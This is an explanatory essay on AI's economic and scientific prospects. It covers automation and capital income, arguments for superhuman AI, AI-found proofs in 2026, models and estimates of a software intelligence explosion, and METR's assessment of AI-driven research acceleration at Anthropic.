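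Public opinion offers some support for such rules. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. According to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, respondents accepted automation in about 30% of occupations today, and in 58% if AI were better and cheaper than a person. Harvard's D3 institute reports that respondents rejected automation however good the AI was in only a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. The respondents were judging imagined machines, and people may change their minds when they see the machines work and compare prices.

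Reserving jobs for people becomes more expensive as machines improve. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. Wages keep rising instead of collapsing, but the economy loses a little output at first and eventually almost all the output it could have had. Some protections might also become hard to defend. If AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones, defendants would have good reason to demand them.

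### Living on income from capital

If wages supply only a small part of national income, most people's living standards will depend on what they own or what others give them. Someone with $20,000 in shares that pay 5% receives $1,000 a year. If automation raised dividends tenfold, that person would receive $10,000 a year, while someone with no shares would still receive no dividends.

Ownership is very unequal. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

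The real figure could be higher still, because people hold different mixes of assets. *Capital in the 22nd Century* reports that about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of the population holds about half its wealth in housing, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce chips or robots. Past investment also helped workers, because more machines made each worker more valuable. Under full automation that effect would largely disappear. Without taxes or public ownership to spread the income, people who didn't already own capital would have only low wages to buy it with.

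## Why might AI go far beyond human ability?

Machines could do every kind of work without doing it better than people. The case that AI will go much further begins with the origins of human ability. Evolution favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and raise children, and those brains had to fit in a body. Engineers who build computers face different limits, several of which are much looser.

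### What limits a brain

The human brain has biological limits that don't apply to AI. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, so a much larger brain would make birth more dangerous. The brain also needs about 20 watts, a fifth of the energy an adult uses at rest, and for most of history people had to find that energy as food every day. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip's clock ticks billions of times a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, and light in an optical fibre travels more than a million times faster. People also die, so each new scientist has to learn the subject from the beginning, and might train until 30 and then work for another 40 years.

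Brains are very efficient, but engineers can give AI far more power than a brain uses. A single AI chip can draw 50 times as much power as a brain, and a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much as 50 million brains. Physics also leaves room for much better computers. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could do at most 10^40 operations a second. Nobody knows how much computing power a human-level mind needs, but the estimates that the paper cites range from 10^11 to 10^25 operations a second. The highest, for a detailed simulation of a brain, is still a million billion times lower than Lloyd's limit.

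Extra computing power adds ability only if a mind made of software can use it, because a fast computer can still run a useless program.

### The advantages of being software

Sotala lists several ways AI could surpass people. A mind that ran 10% faster than a person's would gain more than a month of thinking time each year. With more memory and processors, it could follow more trains of thought at once and consider more facts in each decision. An AI would also be cheap to copy. Raising an American child to 18 cost between $216,000 and $252,000 when Sotala was writing, and the child then needed further training, while a copy of a program needs only hardware to run on. Once one copy had learned a skill, it could share that skill with all the others.

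Software can also improve without better hardware. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

Today's AI has only some of these advantages. Companies already run many copies of a model, all with the same knowledge. But what one copy learns during a conversation doesn't reach the others unless someone stores it where they can read it or retrains the model. Redesign is also harder than Sotala hoped. Nobody fully understands what a language model's billions of parameters do, so developers mostly improve models by training new ones. Sotala also expected digital minds to avoid human failings such as boredom and wishful thinking. Language models don't get bored, but they can pick up human biases from the human writing they learn from.

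*Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom, 2014) describes three forms of superintelligence that help sort these advantages. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation across many general areas. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much better at thinking.

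Quality of thought is harder to picture than speed or numbers. A chimpanzee would not work out calculus in a thousand years, and a thousand chimpanzees would probably do no better. There may likewise be ideas that no number of people could reach. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes biological minds as a small part of a much larger space of possible minds, which makes this plausible. But nobody can give an example of a thought that people can't think, so the case for speed and numbers is easier to test.

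One objection is that collective superintelligence is nothing new. The philosopher James Bach has argued that companies, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AI would only give them more of the kind of power they already have. Sotala replies that an organisation can add members but can't make them think faster or give them new mental abilities, and that it gets less efficient as it grows.

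### A million copies at ten times human speed

Suppose a company runs a million copies of an AI as good as a skilled researcher, and each copy thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, and a year has 8,760 hours, so each copy does about 44 years of human work in a year (8,760 × 10 / 2,000). Together, the copies do about 44 million years of work. UNESCO counted the equivalent of about 9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018, so the company would have roughly five times as much research labour as the world had then.

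It would not make discoveries five times as fast in every field, because some work has to happen in order. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the gain from splitting up a job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

Here *f* is the share of the work that can be split up among workers, and *n* is the number of workers. If *f* is 95%, even a million workers can finish only about 20 times as fast as one. Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 years, including 50 years of work that can't be split up. The copies would need about 14 months for those 50 years of work and 11 minutes for the rest. Another million copies would save less than six minutes.

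Waiting is another obstacle. A medical study might involve two years of thinking and three years of following patients. The copies would do the thinking in 17 days, but the study would still take just over three years. They could plan thousands of other studies in the meantime, though people or robots would have to build the laboratories and recruit the patients. A million copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistakes, so they might be worse at catching errors than a million different people.

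Mathematics avoids most of these problems, since it rarely requires an experiment. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a millennium prize math problem*, OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on a famous problem in September 2026. If each agent worked only at human speed, together they did about 440 years of one person's full-time work in less than four days.

### Why progress need not stop at the human level

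These advantages would apply even to a mind no cleverer than a person's, but the philosopher David Chalmers gives a reason to expect cleverer ones. In *The Singularity* (2010), he calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't get cleverer children by getting better at reproduction. Simulating a brain isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond some point a more exact simulation is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, improving that method should soon produce AI that is more intelligent than people.

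Chalmers finds little reason to believe that human intelligence is the highest possible, that every small change from it would be for the worse, or that people's ability to build minds might run out exactly when they have matched their own. The size of the birth canal and the scarcity of food limited the human brain as it evolved, and it would be a strange coincidence if those limits had left it at the highest level possible.

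The argument is weaker on how far and how fast AI would go. A method can be extendible and still bring smaller gains for more effort each time. Chalmers relies on AI designing better AI to get from slightly above human level to far above it, and that claim needs separate evidence.

### Learning more than people know

Language models learn by predicting human writing, but this doesn't necessarily limit them to human ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, pointed out in 2023 that scientists reporting an experiment only have to write down what happened, while a model predicting their results has to understand the experiment well enough to guess the outcome. A model also learns from millions of writers, who together know more than any one person.

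Search can go further still. Suppose a model proves a theorem in 1% of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct proof. In 500 attempts, the model has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of succeeding at least once. Reinforcement learning then makes the steps that worked more likely, so the model succeeds more often and can start finding proofs that were previously out of reach. This process requires a reliable way to check proofs, but no person needs to have found them first.

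The board game Go provided an early example of AI surpassing human ability. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used both to look ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network had suggested, so training taught the network to choose the search's moves, as well as to predict the winner of each game. Searching with the improved network then produced even better moves.

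After three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A similar network that DeepMind trained on human games was better at predicting human moves but worse at playing. AlphaZero also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi through self-play. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

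### What AI proved in 2026

AI's success at games did not show whether it could surpass people on problems they care about for other reasons, because games have exact rules and a clear winner. In 2026, AI surpassed people on such problems in mathematics.

| Date | Result | Form of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| July | Any network in which no single link holds two parts together has a set of loops that covers each link exactly twice (the cycle double cover conjecture) | Short written proof |
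| September | The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down in three dimensions when a smooth force acts on a smooth flow | Lean and written |
| November 20 | The Euler equations, for fluids without viscosity, can break down in three dimensions with no outside force | Lean and written |
| November 20 | The Navier–Stokes equations can also break down with no outside force | Lean and a rough written proof |
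| November 20 | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Lean only, 17 million lines |
| November 24 | The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false | Lean and written |

Lean is a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Because AI has become good at finding bugs in such programs, mathematicians also use other checkers that different people wrote. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building one that comes with its own formal proof of correctness.

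The Riemann hypothesis shows how thorough the checking can be. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of a generalized version of the hypothesis, developed with the company's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof for the original hypothesis. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof.

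People contributed very different amounts to these results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*, which contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Some of the 377 lack a Lean proof, and the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that some of those could have problems. The prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture included an instruction not to give up, according to *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026). The September fluid result is harder to credit to AI alone because of a dispute over outside mathematicians' unpublished research, described in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026).

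The Hirsch result allows an unusually direct comparison with collective human effort. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading two open online collaborations, one in 2010 on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and one in 2015–16 on the sunflower conjecture, which concerns patterns that must appear in large families of sets. Neither succeeded, and OpenAI released solutions to both conjectures on the same day.

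Some philosophers think these achievements are less than they seem. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, argue that a certified answer is not a real solution until mathematicians can understand the proof and use its ideas. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. At ten pages a working day, one person would need about 100 years to read them. The Euler proof is readable, however, and Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, considers it the best understood of the three from November 20.

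Training on human text did not prevent AI from finding correct proofs that people had sought for decades. De Toffoli and Duede are right that understanding matters too, and the length of a 250,000-page proof may partly reflect clumsiness rather than depth. Mathematics is close to ideal for search and reinforcement learning, so these proofs are weaker evidence about fields where nobody can check an answer quickly. AI has so far done much worse on tasks that need judgment.

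### Is there a single scale to go beyond?

Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. The AI researcher François Chollet, who later created the ARC tests, argued the same year that intelligence is always specialised for a particular body and environment. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He added that most of a person's problem-solving ability comes from civilisation, including books, tools and other people, rather than from the brain.

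These are good reasons not to treat intelligence as a single quantity. But most researchers define superintelligence as being much better than humans at virtually every cognitive task, which doesn't require an overall score. A decathlete who beats a rival in all ten events is the better athlete, whatever weight each event gets. AI can also use civilisation's books and tools, and copies of it can work together.

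Chalmers restates the case without using the word "intelligence". If a specific skill, such as programming, helps a system build systems with more of that skill, and scientific reasoning improves along with it, then both could rise far above the human level. Other abilities might or might not rise with them, and each has to be considered separately. Chalmers thinks scientific ability is more likely to rise this way than happiness.

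A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that ability has no natural unit, unlike length or weight. For example, a model's time horizon can grow exponentially in hours but in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Both descriptions are correct, but neither shows how much more capable the model has become. Chalmers defines superintelligence as at least as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse, which nobody could measure. He also concedes that an argument for explosive growth on one scale will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

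So "a thousand times smarter" is not a meaningful forecast. People can still compare measurable results, such as how many days ahead weather forecasts are accurate or what share of drugs work. The claim that AI will vastly exceed people therefore has to mean something different in each field.

### Problems that stay hard

Some problems may be too hard for any mind. For certain scheduling and routing problems, every known method that guarantees the best answer takes exponentially longer as the problem grows. If each added yes-or-no choice doubled the work, a system a million times faster than today's computers could handle only about 20 more choices in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million.

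In practice, good answers are often enough. Researchers found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points in 2006, though the general problem is intractable as far as anyone knows. The Hirsch result is another example. The simplex method, a standard way to plan production or transport, moves from corner to corner along the edges of a many-dimensional shape. The disproof shows that some shapes have no short path between certain corners, so the textbook method can't always be fast. But Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, points out that the smallest such shape in the proof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and that versions of the method that slightly alter the problem's limits avoid the difficulty.

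Limits that experts take for granted can also turn out to be wrong. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as reported in Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. If it is false, faster methods exist, but they could still be too slow for large puzzles.

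In chaotic systems, better reasoning can't replace missing measurements. If a forecast's error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Other knowledge requires slow experiments. If existing data don't contain the answer, reasoning alone can't reveal what a drug does to patients after five years. A better scientist could choose more informative experiments and so need fewer of them, which might save decades over a whole research programme, but couldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

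These objections point to limits on what AI could do, but the same limits apply to people. How far AI could surpass people depends on how far below those limits people are now.

### How much room is left in each field?

Checkers leaves AI almost no room to exceed the best human players. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the game ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. The champion Marion Tinsley had lost only seven games in 45 years, so even a perfect player could hardly have done much better against him. In chess, which is unsolved, AI vastly exceeds human ability. The best programs are rated roughly 700 points above the best people. By the usual rating formula, a player that far behind scores less than 2% of the available points, so the programs would win or draw practically every game.

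Weather forecasting has a little more room to improve. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that day-to-day weather outside the tropics becomes unpredictable after about two weeks, while good forecasts reached about ten days. A perfect forecaster might add only a few days. New mathematics would not help much. Tao (2026) wrote shortly before the Navier–Stokes result that settling the problem would not transform weather prediction, because scientists already understand well what their fluid simulations can and can't do. But AI can make forecasts far faster than older methods. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) made a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

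The limits of persuasion are less certain because listeners can distrust a speaker, hear the other side or stop listening. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. That advantage is real but not overwhelming, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will ever do much better than trained people. AI's larger advantage is probably scale, since it could hold a different conversation with each of a hundred million voters.

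Drug design has much more room for improvement. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, companies would need two candidates for each approved drug instead of ten. The rate can't exceed 100%, so on this measure AI could do at most ten times better than people do now. The quality of the drugs themselves has no such limit, and an AI that understood cells much better than people do might find treatments for diseases that have none. Progress would still be slow, because patients would have to take the new drugs for years before anyone knew all the effects.

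Mathematics has no known upper limit. Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no fixed set of rules can settle every mathematical question, so nobody can completely solve mathematics as Schaeffer solved checkers. AI could exceed people in mathematics by proving in a week what would take them centuries, or by using proofs too long for anyone to read. But De Toffoli and Duede point out that mathematicians also invent concepts, connect distant areas and decide which questions are worth asking. The results of 2026 mostly answer questions people had already asked, so they are much weaker evidence that AI will far exceed mathematicians at these other tasks.

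## Could AI speed up its own improvement?

Chalmers relies on the idea that AI could design better AI, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to help them control it.

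Good's argument shows that AI could keep improving without people, but not that the improvement would speed up, since each gain may take more effort than the last. An intelligence explosion requires research ability to grow faster than the research gets harder.

### A model of the feedback loop

In the usual model, software quality is the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, so when it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Cumulative research effort is all the work that has gone into improving the software. The key quantity, *r*, is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

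Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling software quality requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But the chips now do research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the next four go as follows.

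| Doubling of software quality | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Third | 3 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 6 months | 96 months |
| Total, for a 32-fold improvement | 17 months | 30 months | 186 months |

When *r* is 1, software improves at a steady exponential rate. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes growth as potentially hyperbolic when *r* is above 1 and gradually slowing when *r* is below 1. With *r* at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months. That is impossible because a fixed set of chips can do only so much, however good the software is. At some point, *r* would have to fall. The model is useful early on, when software still has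 plenty of room to improve.

The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up, but not how fast it starts. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human AI researchers today. Progress would then become much faster, though it would slow down afterwards if *r* were below 1.

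### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four measures of efficiency. The main one is the rate of decline in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test. Pooled efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates, in logarithms, gives an *r* of 1.07.

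Tadepalli compares this with estimates by Eth and Davidson, by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), and by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025). The last column below applies the formula to each central estimate.

| Estimate | Based on | *r* | Range | Second doubling, if the first takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | None given | 1 to 4 | 3.6 to 6 months |
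| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 4.3 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 5.2 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 5.3 months |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 5.7 months |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 6.9 months |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most ranges include values both above and below 1. A value just above 1 wouldn't look much like an explosion. At 1.07, ten doublings would take 49 months, compared with 62 months at 0.99, so for several years it would be hard to tell which value was right.

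The data are also poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that researchers can measure the effort put into software and the resulting progress only very imperfectly. Counting staff, for example, leaves out the growing number of chips they use for experiments. If those chips produced part of the past progress, staff produced less of it, and the estimates of *r* are too high for a world where the number of chips stays fixed.

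A single value of *r* also treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion, because with better efficiency alone, the tasks that still need people delay the rest, and better capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks.

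Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 of its tasks, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives a return on research of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1. The return for efficiency is 1.07, as shown in the table. In 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, 49% produced an explosion. The share was zero when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range and 85% when it was in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli warns that the inputs are too uncertain to treat 49% as the probability of an explosion.

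The capability figure is probably too optimistic because it is based on the assumption that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon. Choosing which experiment to run might take an expert only an hour and still be too hard for an AI that can complete week-long coding tasks.

### Do researchers or chips limit progress?

Tadepalli's model covers only the chips that run AI researchers. Researchers also need chips for experiments, since they usually test a new training method by training models with it. If a company had a million AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of their ideas might have to wait to be tested.

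How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The table shows how total research effort changes when labour grows but compute doesn't, assuming both matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
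| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 30 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, adding researchers can speed up progress only to a certain point. Economic models of AI-driven growth usually set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, according to Tadepalli, based partly on how capital and labour substitute for each other across the whole economy. If the same range applies to AI research, compute would cap the feedback loop at a few times today's pace. The first version of Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) says some economists hold an even stronger view, that faster growth in labour makes little difference unless compute also grows faster.

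Davidson's colleagues at Forethought, a research institute, expect compute to limit progress less. Eth and Davidson accept that experiments and the months needed to train each new model would slow AI development. But better algorithms have also reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need, so the same chips can run more of them each year. On this view, compute might limit progress only after the pace has become several times faster.

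Whole-economy data are a weak guide here because the relationship between looms and weavers is not much like that between chips and programmers. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) looked at AI companies directly, but Tadepalli notes that their estimates of how well researchers can substitute for chips range from not at all to easily. The result depends on whether they account for the growing size of leading-edge experiments. Researchers can make up for scarce chips with careful thought only if they can test their ideas on small models rather than at full scale.

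Some improvements do need large training runs to show their full benefit. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new model design saves 10% on a small run but quadruples efficiency on one 100,000 times larger. Past growth in compute would have uncovered many such gains, which would stop appearing if compute stopped growing. Past data would therefore make an explosion look more likely than it is. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. Davidson is guessing about how companies work internally, and asks them to publish the data.

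### AI's share of the work in AI companies

The loop can start before AI can do all the research, because AI that does some of it already adds research effort. Anthropic has published the most figures. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An October securities filing, reported by Infobae, put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times and said Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

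Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and Anthropic says that "eight times" almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The increase is still evidence of some gain. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how far AI has automated its model research as a whole. Tadepalli describes how the company sorted this research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they took and rated how automated each one was. By the company's estimate, published in September 2026, Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised it, and the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. The company has not published the individual tasks, so outsiders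 can't check whether the 26% includes any of the work that matters most.

One public test suggests that AI working alone was still only a modest help earlier in the year. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and some of their inventions have spread to much larger models. METR interviewed two contributors and estimated that making training 1% faster costs about $2,500 of human labour. It then had AI agents try, and calculated the budget above which people would have been better value. For the best models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, that budget was at most about $3,000. Beyond that, the agents ran out of useful ideas faster than people do. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, which fits the compute objection, although METR thinks a better setup would have wasted less.

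### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Since people and AI now do research together, a test of AI alone can miss much of its effect. The alternative is to check whether a company that uses a lot of AI is improving its models faster. METR did this at Anthropic, with more access than any previous outside group.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

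METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

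When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic.

The shape of the trend is uncertain too, and it matters because a jump from a larger model is a weaker sign of a feedback loop than a lasting change in pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, and no other change in pace. Scores for unreleased models make that hard to believe. But a pseudonymous commenter redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and found that a jump followed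 by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though they saw "signs of life". According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

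Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes METR's analysis of specific bottlenecks and its reasons for the 80% guess. The published benchmark data can support the claim that Anthropic has sped up, but readers have to trust METR's judgment that AI is the main cause. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and it openly criticised the redactions, although it noted that it might lose future access by doing so.

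Whether the figure is just below or just above two matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it if its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's ranges are so wide that no available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2.

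### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because progress doesn't depend on their labour alone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The calculation assumes that AI's abilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so software has to supply all the extra progress. If software used to account for half of the growth, it must now improve three times as fast for the overall growth rate to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If it accounted for two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to two to three times, because both the speed-up and AI's part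 in it are uncertain.

Next, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better software, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Research effort then rises with the square root of labour, so doubling the effort takes four times as much labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to speed people up more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the uplift (how many times faster people work with AI than without it) would be perhaps ten. It would be as if researchers lived through ten days for every day that passed outside the company. This differs from giving each researcher nine assistants, who would get in each other's way.

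The second step strongly affects the answer, and its assumption rules out the strongest form of the compute objection. With an elasticity of 2, about three to six times as much labour would be needed, instead of four to nine. With 0.83, it would be between four and twelve times as much. With 0.5, research effort could never more than double, so software progress could not become three times as fast however much AI helped.

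The estimate depends just as much on the starting figure. If Anthropic's progress is really 1.4 times as fast, the first two steps give an uplift of only about three, even if AI caused the whole acceleration. So AI probably speeds up researchers by more than it speeds up progress, but ten is only one plausible value for the researchers' uplift.

### Surveys and trials

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, close to the calculated figure, but self-reports like these can be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey used in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

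People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR trial, run from February to June 2025, in which experienced open-source programmers took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgment is still a reason to doubt self-reports.

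METR began repeating the trial in August 2025, but more and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expected to gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make AI's benefit look smaller than it was. METR also couldn't measure working time reliably when people ran several agents at once.

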